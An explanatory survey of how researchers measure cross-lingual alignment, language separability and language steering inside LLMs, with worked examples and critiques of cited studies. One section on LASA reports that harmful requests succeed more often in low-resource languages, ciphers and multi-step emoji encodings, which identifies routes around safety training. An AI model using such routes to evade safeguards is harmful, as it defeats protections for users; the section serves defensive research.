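Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, doesn't compare a sentence directly with its translation. It measures whether sentences that lie close together in English also lie close together in French. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. Let X be a table with one row per English sentence and one column per dimension, and Y the same table for the translations, in the same order. After subtracting the mean of each column,

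CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

CKA stays the same when we shift, rotate or reflect all the French vectors together, or multiply them all by one number. This helps when French activations are simply a shifted copy of the English ones. It also allows comparisons between monolingual models that share no parameters, as in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026). But a high CKA doesn't mean that translations are neighbours. In the early layer of the four-word example, if we reverse the sign of the meaning value in French, *chat* becomes (10, −1, −1) and *chien* becomes (10, 1, −1). The nearest French word to *cat* is then *chien*, so retrieval finds no correct translations, but CKA is still exactly 1.

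*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) averages CKA over all language pairs and uses the layer with the highest average as a candidate place to delete a piece of knowledge from every language at once. A few very large dimensions can inflate CKA even between untrained networks, so it is safest to also report CKA for shuffled translation pairs and for an untrained copy of the model.

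A related method measures the overlap between the five sentences closest to an English sentence and the five closest to its translation. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that this overlap peaks in the middle layers of LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows even more freedom. It finds one weighted combination of the English dimensions and one of the French dimensions whose values correlate as strongly as possible over the translation pairs:

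ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

It then finds the next-best pair of combinations that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest summary is the average of all these correlations. A variant called SVCCA discards low-variance directions first, because they are mostly noise. Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, developed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the combinations that account for more of the layer's activation:

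PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

with αᵢ as the weight of combination i.

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of one language's activations, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. A high score therefore means that a linear map could recover much of one language's activations from the other's, even if the two sets of activations are far apart or later layers don't use what they have in common.

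This freedom also requires a lot of data. Kornblith and colleagues proved that no measure with this freedom can give meaningful results when there are more dimensions than data points, because some combination of dimensions will then fit almost anything. FLORES-200 has only about half as many sentences per language as Llama-3.1-8B has dimensions, so plain CCA would give near-perfect correlations even for shuffled translations.

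The researchers used 20,000 translation pairs, which is enough for the Finnish-English models' 2,048 dimensions. PWCCA rose slowly in the early layers and rapidly in the early middle ones, stayed near its peak of about 0.7 until layer 22, and then fell slightly. These scores were well above those for shuffled pairs and for the untrained model, and they are much better evidence of shared structure than the cosine curve. The small drop at the end suggests that the last layers mostly rearrange this structure instead of removing it. The peak was the same however much translated text the models were trained on, even for the model trained without added translations. A bump in the middle layers had appeared after only 5,000 of about 95,000 training steps.

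### Which measures predict transfer

Passing a control shows that a measure picks up something real, but not that it matters for performance. Holmström and colleagues examined the link to performance by fine-tuning their 21 models on English data for five tasks and testing their accuracy in up to nine other languages. They ranked the models by each measure and by accuracy, and correlated the rankings.

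| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | The layout of sentences in two languages | 0.14 |
| Gaussian mixture dominance | How often a token fits another language's cluster better than its own | 0.52 |
| Average neuron correlation | Each neuron's activity on translated sentences | 0.84 |
| Interlingual local overlap | How often a token's five nearest neighbours include other languages | 0.90 |

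Interlingual local overlap was the only measure that also predicted transfer among models of the same family, where architecture and training data are similar. Subtracting the layer's mean changed the overlap by 0.003 on average, so the shared offset that inflates raw cosines hardly affects it. In Bloom and Qwen3, the overlap rose through the middle layers and fell towards the output. Because it counts languages instead of matching sentences, it needs no translations, but it can't show whether neighbouring tokens mean the same thing.

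The mixture score did badly because it first reduces the activations to the directions that contain 98% of their variance. In the highest-scoring models, that left two directions out of a thousand or more at the peak layer, and almost all the information about language was in the discarded ones.

CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models, and even OPT-6.7B, which Meta trained almost entirely on English, scored 0.58. Yet *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that CKA in the last layer predicts how well examples in one language help a model with questions in another, and predicts it better than linguistic similarity does. These findings are compatible because CKA may be able to rank language pairs within one model, where the distorting dimensions are largely the same for every pair, but not to rank different models.

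### Silhouette scores by language and by meaning

The measures so far don't show whether meaning or language has more influence on how a layer arranges its activations. Silhouette scores can. They measure how well a given grouping fits the data. For each point,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups, and negative when points are closer to another group than to their own.

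Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, compute the average score twice on the same activations. One calculation puts all sentences in the same language into a group, and the other puts all translations of the same sentence into a group. They define the "semantic bottleneck" as the layer where the score by meaning exceeds the score by language by the most. In the four-word example, with straight-line distances, the results are:

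| Layer | Retrieval | CKA | Silhouette by meaning | Silhouette by language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100% | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Middle | 100% | 1 | 0.68 | −0.31 | 0.98 |
| Late | 100% | 1 | −0.39 | 0.80 | −1.19 |

Retrieval and CKA scores are perfect at every layer, so only the silhouette scores show that words group mainly by meaning in the middle and by language at the end. A classifier still identifies the language of every word in the middle layer, so the negative silhouette score by language there doesn't mean that the language signal is gone.

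Comparing sentences with language means can't show whether language or content dominates a layer, because averaging over a whole language cancels out the meaning. In the invented middle layer, *cat* is closer to the English mean than to the French one, even though it is much closer to *chat* than to *dog*. Martins and Dunn concluded that language dominates content at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B because nearly every sentence lay closest to its own language's mean. That result is also compatible with a semantic bottleneck, although it doesn't show that this small model has one.

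In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score by language was high at both ends of the network and low in the middle, and the score by meaning did the opposite. The bottleneck was layer 14 of 32. In six Qwen models it lay between 45% (Qwen2.5-32B) and 68% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the way through the network, so its relative depth varied even within the Qwen2.5 family. The exact layer probably also depends on the sample, because with more sentences the nearest other sentence group tends to be closer, which lowers the score by meaning. But Yang and colleagues found the same location with three different translation systems.

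### Safety training at the bottleneck layer

Yang and colleagues used this layer to address a known weakness in safety training. Developers do most of this training in widely used languages, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in Swahili. If the middle layers represent the request similarly in both languages, a safety signal taken from those layers should work for both.

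In their method, LASA, they find the bottleneck layer, train a small classifier on its activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and then train the model to respond using the classifier's output as an additional input. They did all the safety training in English, Chinese and Korean. They tested on ten languages and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, with GPT-4o as the judge.

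For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rate fell from 24.7% to 2.8% with LASA. KTO, the best of six standard training methods, reached 4.4%, so most of the improvement didn't require the bottleneck. LASA's advantage was larger in languages absent from the training data. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate for Swahili on one benchmark was 56% before training, 44 to 57% after the standard methods, and 13% after LASA. However, KTO did slightly better than LASA with the Llama model in Bengali on the other benchmark (15% against 17%).

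LASA's most relevant test of depth moved the classifier to two layers near the input and two near the output of the Llama model. The attack success rate rose with distance from the bottleneck, reaching 8.0% at the final layer. This supports using a middle layer, but five layers are too few to show that layer 14 is better than, say, layer 12 or 18. *OMNIGUARD* (2025), a safety filter for many languages, also chooses its layer with a score based on translated pairs, and in one model that score peaked at layer 57 of 81, a relative depth of 0.70. The score was much lower for text in ciphers, so a filter that depends on shared meaning is likely to be weaker there. LASA has a similar limit. When harmful requests used emoji whose meaning the model had to work out in several steps, attacks succeeded 11% of the time against LASA and 4% against one of the standard methods.

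## Measuring how well languages can be told apart at each layer

A layer that represents translations similarly can still encode the input language, so researchers measure alignment and language separability separately. In generative models, language classifiers do much better than chance at every layer after the embedding lookup table. Results differ on which layers have the strongest language signal, mostly because studies use different classifiers, tokens and languages.

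### How the classifiers work

A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a table of weights W, which has one row per language, and adds a constant for each language:

scores = Wh + b

Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability the softmax function assigns to the correct language. In the four-word example, a probe needs only the weights (0, 0, 1) for English and (0, 0, −1) for French. A high score means that some weighted sum of the layer's values separates the languages. It doesn't show how large the difference is or whether later layers use it.

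A small nonlinear probe, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds an intermediate step:

scores = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This allows curved boundaries between languages. If an MLP clearly beats a linear probe, the layer contains language information that no single weighted sum can extract.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) calculates a direction directly from the data. For languages A and B, it is

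v = Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B)

where μ_A and μ_B are the language means and Σ is the covariance within a language, which records how much the dimensions vary, separately and together, among texts in the same language. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons. The Fisher ratio then measures the separation along v:

J = (v·μ_A − v·μ_B)² / (vᵀΣv)

This is the squared distance between the two means divided by the variance within each language.

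A nearest-centroid test, like the one Martins and Dunn ran on Europarl, assigns each text to the language with the closest mean. It needs no training beyond computing the means, but it ignores the variance within languages. Suppose two languages differ by 2 in each of two dimensions, and texts in the same language have a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. If the values are independent and follow a bell curve, the nearest-centroid test is right 58% of the time, while LDA, which mostly ignores the first dimension, is right 84% of the time. A high nearest-centroid score is therefore stronger evidence of a large difference between languages than a high probe score is.

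Script and topic can distort the results of all these methods. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), which fits a mixture of bell curves to each layer, also warns about tokenisation. A control with shuffled labels detects none of these three problems.

### The jump between layer 0 and layer 1

The last-token result that Kim and Lee reported for Llama-3.1-8B is part of a larger study of six models. They trained linear and MLP probes on every layer, using 5,000 training and 2,500 validation sentences in each of English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. These are the accuracies, averaged over the five languages:

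| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Last layer | All layers, linear | All layers, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8% | 95.0% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9% | 93.4% | 88.4% | 85.5% | 89.9% |

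Kim and Lee give 99.8% as the average accuracy of their linear probes, but in their table no model averages more than 96.2%, and the mean across the six models is 93.2%. The averages may include layer 0, which would explain part of the gap, since 32 layers at 99.8% and one at 20% average 97.4%. In an extended version of the study, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Kim and Lee instead emphasise the jump in accuracy from layer 0 to layer 1, which ranges from 73.5 to 80.7 points across models.

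In five of the six models, the MLP and linear averages differ by at most half a point, so a linear probe finds nearly all the language information that a small nonlinear one can. In the sixth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the MLP does 4.5 points better. The six models come from only three families, because OpenMath2 derives from Llama 3.1 and two of the others derive from Qwen2.5.

Kim and Lee suggest that the separation at the first layer may be inherent in the architecture, but the layer 0 scores for individual languages suggest a different explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored exactly 20.0% on each of the five languages. In OpenMath2-8B, it scored 20% on English, 0% on Spanish and Chinese, and 40% on French and German.

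This would happen if the last token were the same in every sentence, because the probe could then give only one answer at layer 0. In any single run, it would score 100% on one language and 0% on the others. Over five runs with different random seeds, the averages would be multiples of 20 that add up to 100, as they do in both models. Kim and Lee don't give the number of seeds, so this is an inference from the averages.

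Since Chinese was no exception, a padding token or an end marker added by the software is a more likely cause than a shared full stop. The Qwen models' scores at layer 0 aren't multiples of 20, so some of their sentences probably ended differently, but their averages are also close to chance.

If this explanation is right, the jump means that a single layer is enough for the last token to collect language information from the tokens before it. The languages could already have been separable at layer 0, since the lookup table gives *chat* and *cat* different vectors. Probing the average of all the token vectors at layer 0, or the vector of one ordinary token, would test this. The choice of token may also explain why the linear probe's accuracy on Chinese was only 65.0% at layer 1 of OpenR1-7B and 59.2% at the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B, even though Chinese should be easy to recognise by its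 script.

Kim and Lee also assigned each vocabulary token to the language whose row of probe weights was most similar to the token's vector. For each language, they took the layer where it attracted the most tokens and used script and accents to judge what share of those tokens belonged to it. For English, the share was 69% in the two models trained mostly on English and 54% in the three Qwen models, which had more Chinese training data. For Chinese, the shares were 3.9% and 16.4%.

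They interpret this as an effect of the training data on the model's geometry. But a vocabulary with more Chinese tokens could also produce a higher share by chance. The shares for Spanish, French and German were below 2%, but the count misses the many words in these languages that have no accents. The method is also unreliable for locating language by depth, since German attracted the most tokens at the last layer in three models and in the first fifth of the network in the other three.

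### Two hundred languages in a small model

Martins and Dunn used mean pooling, so identical last tokens can't explain their results. Their nearest-centroid test on Spanish, Portuguese and French gave similar results at all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The lowest score for any language at any layer was 96.5% on Europarl and 92.1% on TED talks. These lows were at layers 2 and 3.

Their classifier for about 200 languages was a logistic regression, a standard linear probe. Its average F1 score barely changed with depth, but scores rose for some languages and fell for others. Spanish rose from 0.93 at layer 1 to 0.97 in the middle layers, and Portuguese from 0.93 to 0.96, while Asturian, a close relative of Spanish, fell from 0.88 to 0.84. Even by this measure, then, not every language is harder to identify in the middle layers.

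The strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese gave less reliable results. These strings drift towards the Spanish mean, and Martins and Dunn conclude from this that the model leans towards Spanish. As a control, they put a clearly Portuguese sentence before each string. At layer 14, all the strings in this control were closest to the French mean, and at layer 15 every string in the experiment was, including the Spanish ones. In the last layers, language means computed from parliamentary proceedings evidently don't transfer to these short strings from news sites. Extreme values at the first token may contribute, since they affect the average of a short string more. The lean towards Spanish is better supported at layers 12 and 13, where nearly all the Spanish and Portuguese controls were closest to the right mean and 80 to 90% of the ambiguous strings were closest to the Spanish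 mean.

Martins and Dunn also measured how far the preceding sentence moved a string towards the mean of that sentence's language, averaging only the string's own tokens. A Portuguese sentence moved the strings more than a Spanish one did, which also fits a lean towards Spanish. The movement was small in the first and last layers. They suggest that these layers already identify the language more firmly. A simpler explanation for the first layer is that each token's vector is still close to its lookup-table entry, so the preceding sentence has had little opportunity to change it.

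### Single tokens

Probes that read single tokens score lower, and their accuracy changes more with depth. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained a linear probe at every layer of Bloom-560M, a small relative of Bloom-7.1B. They took one random token from each of 100 sentences per language, using 80 for training and 20 for testing. After 400,000 steps of pretraining, accuracy was 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. With so few training examples, the probes may have missed some of the language information, but that alone wouldn't explain the drop between layers 5 and 14.

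After only 1,000 training steps, accuracy was high at every layer, so the weak first layer and the dip in the middle developed later in training. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that a model with limited capacity saves space by merging its separate representations of the same concept in different languages. The final layers still need information about the language to predict the next token. Accuracy for the encoders mBERT and XLM-R also dipped in the middle layers but was high in the early ones.

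*CLaS-Bench* used web text to train a probe for each of 32 languages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to distinguish that language from all the others. Each probe had 100,000 samples of its own language and as many from the rest, so chance accuracy was 50%. The samples were probably single tokens, as in the benchmark's linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Probe accuracy passed 99% only from layer 14 of 32. LDA accuracy and the Fisher ratio both peaked in the late layers, and Aya Expanse 8B had the same pattern.

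These results seem to conflict with Kim and Lee's 99.8% at layer 1 of nearly the same model, but the tests differ in several ways:

| Study | What the probe reads | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | Last token of a sentence | 5 | 99.8% from layer 1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Martins and Dunn | Average of a sentence's tokens | About 200 | F1 of 0.88 to 0.91 at all layers |
| Riemenschneider and Frank | One random token | Those in both Bloom's training data and a web corpus | 57% at layer 1, with a dip at layer 14 |
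| *CLaS-Bench* | Probably single tokens | 32, one against the rest | Above 99% from layer 14 |

A random token from web text may be a number, a name or a comma, whose own vector contains little information about the language. The model has to add that information from earlier tokens, and there are few of these near the start of a text. The vector of the last token in a complete sentence can include information from all the words before it. An average over the whole sentence includes the vectors of the distinctive words themselves.

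*CLaS-Bench* concludes that early layers encode language-neutral features, but a 99% accuracy threshold can't establish that. A probe with 97% accuracy at layer 3 would miss the threshold despite detecting a strong language signal.

The choice of languages matters as much as the unit of text. Kim and Lee's five languages include no pair as close as Danish and Norwegian or Spanish and Asturian. *CLaS-Bench* includes both Danish and Norwegian. Testing one language against the rest can also hide confusion between related languages. If the other 31 languages contribute equally, Norwegian supplies only 1.6% of the examples for the Danish probe. A probe that labeled every Norwegian token as Danish but made no other errors would still be 98.4% accurate.

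### The geometry of related languages

Confusion between related languages would be easier to predict if researchers knew how the languages' directions lie relative to one another. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For each of the 28 language pairs, they collected translation pairs in which both words are single tokens, subtracted one word's row of the output matrix from the other's, and averaged the differences.

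To stop widely varying dimensions from dominating the comparison between directions, Marinov and colleagues used a covariance-adjusted inner product,

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is now the covariance of the output matrix's rows over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the matrix has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and two language directions are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 99 / 101, or 0.98. The adjusted product is 100/100 − 1/1, which is 0, so after the adjustment the directions are at right angles. LDA makes a similar correction, but uses the covariance within a language.

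With this adjustment, most pairs of directions with no language in common, such as English–French and German–Spanish, were nearly orthogonal. Two directions that share a language should overlap. If each language had its own direction, and these were all orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between English–French and English–German would be 0.5.

The exceptions followed known similarities between languages. French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia partly separated along the Italian–Portuguese direction, although neither language was used to define it. Directions involving German also overlapped with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises its nouns.

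The four languages of each family formed a rough tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to a direction for the family. Marinov and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, in which the model encodes a word's family and its language separately. Most of this geometry is weak evidence, though, because almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron and, as Marinov and colleagues note about their language pairs, unrelated directions there are usually almost at right angles. The distances within each family are more informative, since more closely related languages lay nearer to one another.

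The directions come from the output matrix, at the very end of the network, so these findings don't show which layers represent language. Marinov and colleagues leave a layer-by-layer analysis to future work.

### Why accuracy hides differences between layers

A classifier can't score above 100%, but the distance between languages can keep growing. If the values along the best direction follow a bell curve with the same spread in both languages, a two-way classifier's accuracy is

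accuracy = Φ(√J / 2)

where J is the Fisher ratio and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Averaging 20 independent tokens divides the variance by 20, and so multiplies J by 20:

| Fisher ratio for one token | Accuracy, one token | Accuracy, average of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 84.1% | Above 99.99% |
| 16 | 97.7% | Above 99.99% |
| 64 | 99.997% | Above 99.99% |

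From the first row to the last, the distance between the languages relative to their spread increases eightfold, but the accuracy for averaged sentences rises by just over one point. Real tokens in a sentence aren't independent, so averaging helps less than this, but it still helps. A flat accuracy curve near 100% is therefore compatible with a signal that grows, shrinks or stays the same with depth.

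A probe can also combine many weak signals. Suppose 100 independent dimensions each have a Fisher ratio of 0.25. One dimension alone identifies the language with 60% accuracy, but all 100 together have a Fisher ratio of 25 and identify it with 99.4% accuracy. A probe can therefore detect the language even when the signal in each dimension is too small to affect which sentences lie close together.

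Lopo and colleagues saw this difference in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave the same averaged sentences in 204 languages to a linear probe and to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the 256 closest reference sentences. These are the F1 scores on FLORES-200:

| Model and method | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, linear probe | 94% | 92% | 92% |
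| Qwen2.5-0.5B, nearest neighbours | 84% | 55% | 72% |
| LaBSE, linear probe | 95% | 94% | 71% |
| LaBSE, nearest neighbours | 88% | 79% | 4% |

The linear probe's score is almost flat across Qwen's layers, while the nearest-neighbour score drops by 29 points in the middle and partly recovers. If the middle layer arranges sentences mainly by content, a sentence's closest neighbours come from many languages, and a vote among them often picks the wrong one. In the middle layer of the four-word example, every word's nearest neighbour is its translation, so the nearest-neighbour method gets every language wrong while a linear probe gets every one right. At LaBSE's last layer, the nearest-neighbour method fails almost completely, but the probe still identifies the language most of the time.

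Martins and Dunn's distances also vary with depth, although their accuracy hardly does. Their nearest-centroid accuracy for Portuguese is at least 99.1% at every layer, but the margin between Portuguese and Spanish varies from 1.18 at layer 2 to 1.95 at layer 11. This margin is how much further an average Portuguese sentence lies from the Spanish mean than from the Portuguese mean, in standard deviations of the distances at that layer. It doesn't rise steadily with depth, since it is 1.32 at layer 8 and 1.31 at layer 13.

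The Fisher ratio is better than accuracy for comparing layers because it has no upper limit. It also doesn't change if a layer multiplies all its values by the same number, so a late peak means that the difference between languages has grown relative to the variation within each language. The late peak in *CLaS-Bench* is therefore good evidence that the language signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is strongest near the end. This is compatible with Martins and Dunn's finding that the signal is present throughout a smaller Llama.

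The Fisher ratio also has weaknesses. Like CCA, it needs many more examples than dimensions, which *CLaS-Bench* had, with 100,000 tokens per language. It counts only differences between means, so it misses other ways languages differ. It also doesn't measure whether the model uses a direction, and in *CLaS-Bench* the LDA and probe directions changed the output language much less reliably than differences between language means did. *CLaS-Bench* computed the ratio on ordinary web text, so the late peak could reflect either the input or the output language.

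## Adding and subtracting language vectors

Researchers test whether the language signal that probes detect affects a model's output. They subtract a layer's average activations in one language from its average activations in another, add the difference while the model runs, and check whether the model switches language. It usually does for languages with plenty of training data. This difference works better than the directions that classify languages best, and it often works in layers well below those where the two languages' activations differ most.

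### The arithmetic

The language vector from French to English is the difference between the two languages' mean activations μ at one layer, and steering adds a multiple of it to an activation h:

v = μ(English) − μ(French)

h′ = h + a·v

The number a sets the strength. At a = 1, an activation that equals the French mean lands exactly on the English mean.

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, subtract the average over all languages instead. They compute the mean of each language on FLORES-200, average these means, and subtract the result:

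c = average of μ over all languages

r(English) = μ(English) − c

Because the sentences are translations of one another, c contains their shared content and r contains what is particular to English. To get an English answer to a French question, the researchers add r(English) − r(French). Here c cancels, leaving μ(English) − μ(French), the same vector as before. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) subtracts the mean of only the other languages. If all n languages count equally, the result is r multiplied by n/(n − 1), so it points in the same direction.

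Adding only the target language's vector, r(English), to a French activation moves it towards English but leaves the French part in place. Sterz and colleagues therefore also subtract the source language's vector whenever the question and the answer should be in different languages.

Many researchers also divide v by its length, so that a becomes a distance instead of a multiple of the gap between languages. In the four-word example, the gap is 2 in the early layer and 10 in the late layer, so a step of length 2 turns French into English in the early layer but covers a fifth of the gap in the late one.

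In the late layer, *chat* is (10, 1, −5), and adding the language vector (0, 0, 10) gives (10, 1, 5), which is *cat*. This works because every French word differs from its translation by the same vector. If the meaning coordinate had the opposite sign in French, *chat* would be (10, −1, −5). The French mean and the language vector would not change, but the sum would be (10, −1, 5), which is *dog*.

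The two samples must also match in content. If all the French text were about cats and all the English text about dogs, the language vector would be (0, −2, 10) and *chat* would again become *dog*. Parallel sentences prevent this. *CLaS-Bench* instead averages 10 million tokens of web text per language, which cancels random differences in topic but not systematic ones.

Finally, the later layers have to process the shifted activation as they would an activation from real English text. Comparing activations cannot show this, so researchers have to run the model and read its output.

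### Shifting activations in encoders

Adding and subtracting language vectors predates today's generative models. Pires and colleagues used the mean difference between two languages' sentence vectors to match translated sentences in mBERT. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) applied the same step to single words, subtracting the source language's mean from a word's vector and adding the target language's mean. It then multiplied the result by the output matrix to rank the whole vocabulary as possible translations. It computed each mean from one random token per sentence, assuming that differences between words would cancel out and leave only the language component.

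Chang and colleagues tested this arithmetic on XLM-R in 88 languages. They ran text in language A through the model, added μ(B) − μ(A) to the activations at one layer, and counted how many predicted tokens were in language B's vocabulary. They excluded 945 tokens common to nearly all the languages, such as numbers and punctuation. Without the shift, 75% of the predictions were in language A's vocabulary, and 10% were in language B's because the vocabularies overlap. The shift raised language B's share substantially.

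They then combined the shift with a projection. For each language they found the directions along which its activations vary most (a median of 335 out of 768 dimensions) and applied

Proj(x) = V Vᵀ(x − μ) + μ

where the columns of V are language B's directions and μ is its mean. This keeps the variation along those directions and sets everything else to language B's average. Shift and projection together raised the target language's share of predictions from 10% to 47% and lowered the original language's from 75% to 21%.

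This was good early evidence that the model uses the differences between language means. But Chang and colleagues edited one layer at a time, and the 47% is an average over those layers, so it doesn't show where the arithmetic works best. It also includes words in the target language that don't fit the sentence.

Their finding that languages occupy very similar spaces after centring, at least in layers 6 to 11 of 12, helps explain why a shift works. If two languages' activations form clouds of the same shape, a shift can lay one cloud over the other. But points that line up don't necessarily have the same meaning. In the example with the reversed sign, the French and English clouds have identical shapes, but the shift still turns *chat* into *dog*.

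### Arithmetic on single words

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested word analogies in the smallest Llama-2 model, such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China*, which should give *Beijing*. They placed each word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to" and used the activation of the word's last token as its vector. An answer counted as correct if its vector was the nearest to the result of the sum among all the words in the task. Accuracy on raw activations was 47%.

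They then filtered the activations through the model's attention heads, which are the components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads, called concept induction heads, copy the meaning of an earlier word, while others copy the exact token. What a head passes on from an activation x is O·V·x, where O and V are matrices learned in training. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads,

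L = Σ O·V

and did the same arithmetic on Lx. Accuracy rose to 80%. It stayed as high when they reduced L to its 256 strongest directions out of 4,096, so the meaning needed for these analogies takes up a small part of the activation. The rest includes information such as spelling, which interferes with the sum. For grammatical changes such as *code* to *coding*, heads that copy exact tokens worked better.

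The 47% and 80% figures are for analogies between countries and capitals, not translation. They are still relevant to language vectors because they show how noisy the difference between two individual words is. Averaging over thousands of tokens cancels most of this noise, which is probably why language vectors work on raw activations.

### Steering whole answers

Predicting one word in the right language is much easier than writing an answer in it. *CLaS-Bench* tests the harder task with 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, translated by software and corrected by native speakers. The researchers ask every question in every language and steer the model towards each target language, which gives 2,240 answers per target. Software identifies the language of each answer, and a second model rates its relevance from 0 to 2. The steering score combines the share of answers in the right language,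 F, and the average relevance, R:

score = 2FR / (F + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each steering method at its best layer and strength, were:

| Method | Right language | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Instruction in English ("Respond in German") | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
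| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
| Probe direction | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| LDA direction | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

The difference of means scored above 90 in 19 of the 32 languages, but only 8.5 on Tibetan, 15.6 on Maltese, 32.9 on Georgian and 42.1 on Kazakh. One question in 32 is already in the target language, so a method that changes nothing would still get about 3% of answers in the right language. The language vector got 4.5% for Tibetan, so it had almost no effect there.

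With an English instruction, the model gave 95% of its answers in Maltese, although they earned only about half of the possible relevance points. An inability to write the language therefore doesn't fully explain these failures, and the vector, or the use of one layer and one strength for all 32 languages, must be at fault.

When the researchers added "Respond in English" to questions in all 32 languages, only 3.7% of answers were in English. Steering raised this to 96.3%. Sterz and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 with a different set of questions. When a question in another language asked for an English answer, 11.9% of the lines were in English without steering and 98.7% with it.

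The paper's claim that the difference of means consistently beats every other method does not hold for Aya Expanse 8B, the other model it tests. In that model, English instructions scored 90.2 and the difference of means scored 83.1. The method's advantage over prompting in Llama therefore reflects how poorly Llama follows instructions about language as much as the quality of the vectors.

### Why the best classifier is a poor way to steer

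Linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identify languages almost perfectly from layer 14 on, but steering with their directions rarely changes the language of the answer. Their high relevance score isn't evidence of success, because it doesn't depend on the language of the answer. A model that keeps answering in the original language can still get the top relevance score.

*CLaS-Bench* suggests that the classifiers overfit their training data. A more basic reason, which applies even to a perfect classifier, is that a direction that separates two languages can differ from the direction that leads from one to the other, which is the one steering needs.

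Suppose one value in an activation is 1 for English and −1 for French, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A second value is a tenth of the same noise and doesn't depend on language. A classifier can cancel the noise by subtracting ten times the second value from the first, which leaves exactly 1 or −1. The classifier's direction is then (1, −10), or about (0.1, −1) after scaling to length 1. The English mean minus the French mean is (2, 0), because the second value averages zero in both languages.

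A step of length 2 along the difference of means turns French into English. A step of the same length along the classifier's direction moves the language value by only 0.2 and the second value by 2. That is 20 times the second value's usual standard deviation, so the step pushes the activation into a region it never reached in training. LDA makes the same correction as the classifier, through Σ⁻¹.

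Two other papers support this explanation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows that two groups of activations can overlap considerably along the line between their means and still be easy for a linear classifier to separate. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that in the ideal case where every pair of examples differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector, while other methods often don't.

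Part of the gap in *CLaS-Bench* is due to the experiment's setup, however. The difference of means subtracts the mean of the question's language, so it also pushes away from that language, whereas the probe and LDA directions only distinguish the target language from all the others. *CLaS-Bench* also used 100 times as many tokens for the means as for LDA.

The result for principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions of greatest variation, is even less informative. The researchers took activations from the target language alone and subtracted their mean before applying PCA. Subtracting the mean removes what distinguishes the language from others, so the remaining directions mostly describe variation within the language. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), however, reports that directions derived from PCA reliably changed the output language in seven models from four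 families.

### How the vectors relate to one another

*CLaS-Bench* also compared the language vectors with each other at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their average cosine similarity fell steadily with depth and was lowest in layers 22 to 32, which is part of the researchers' evidence that language-specific structure emerges in the later layers.

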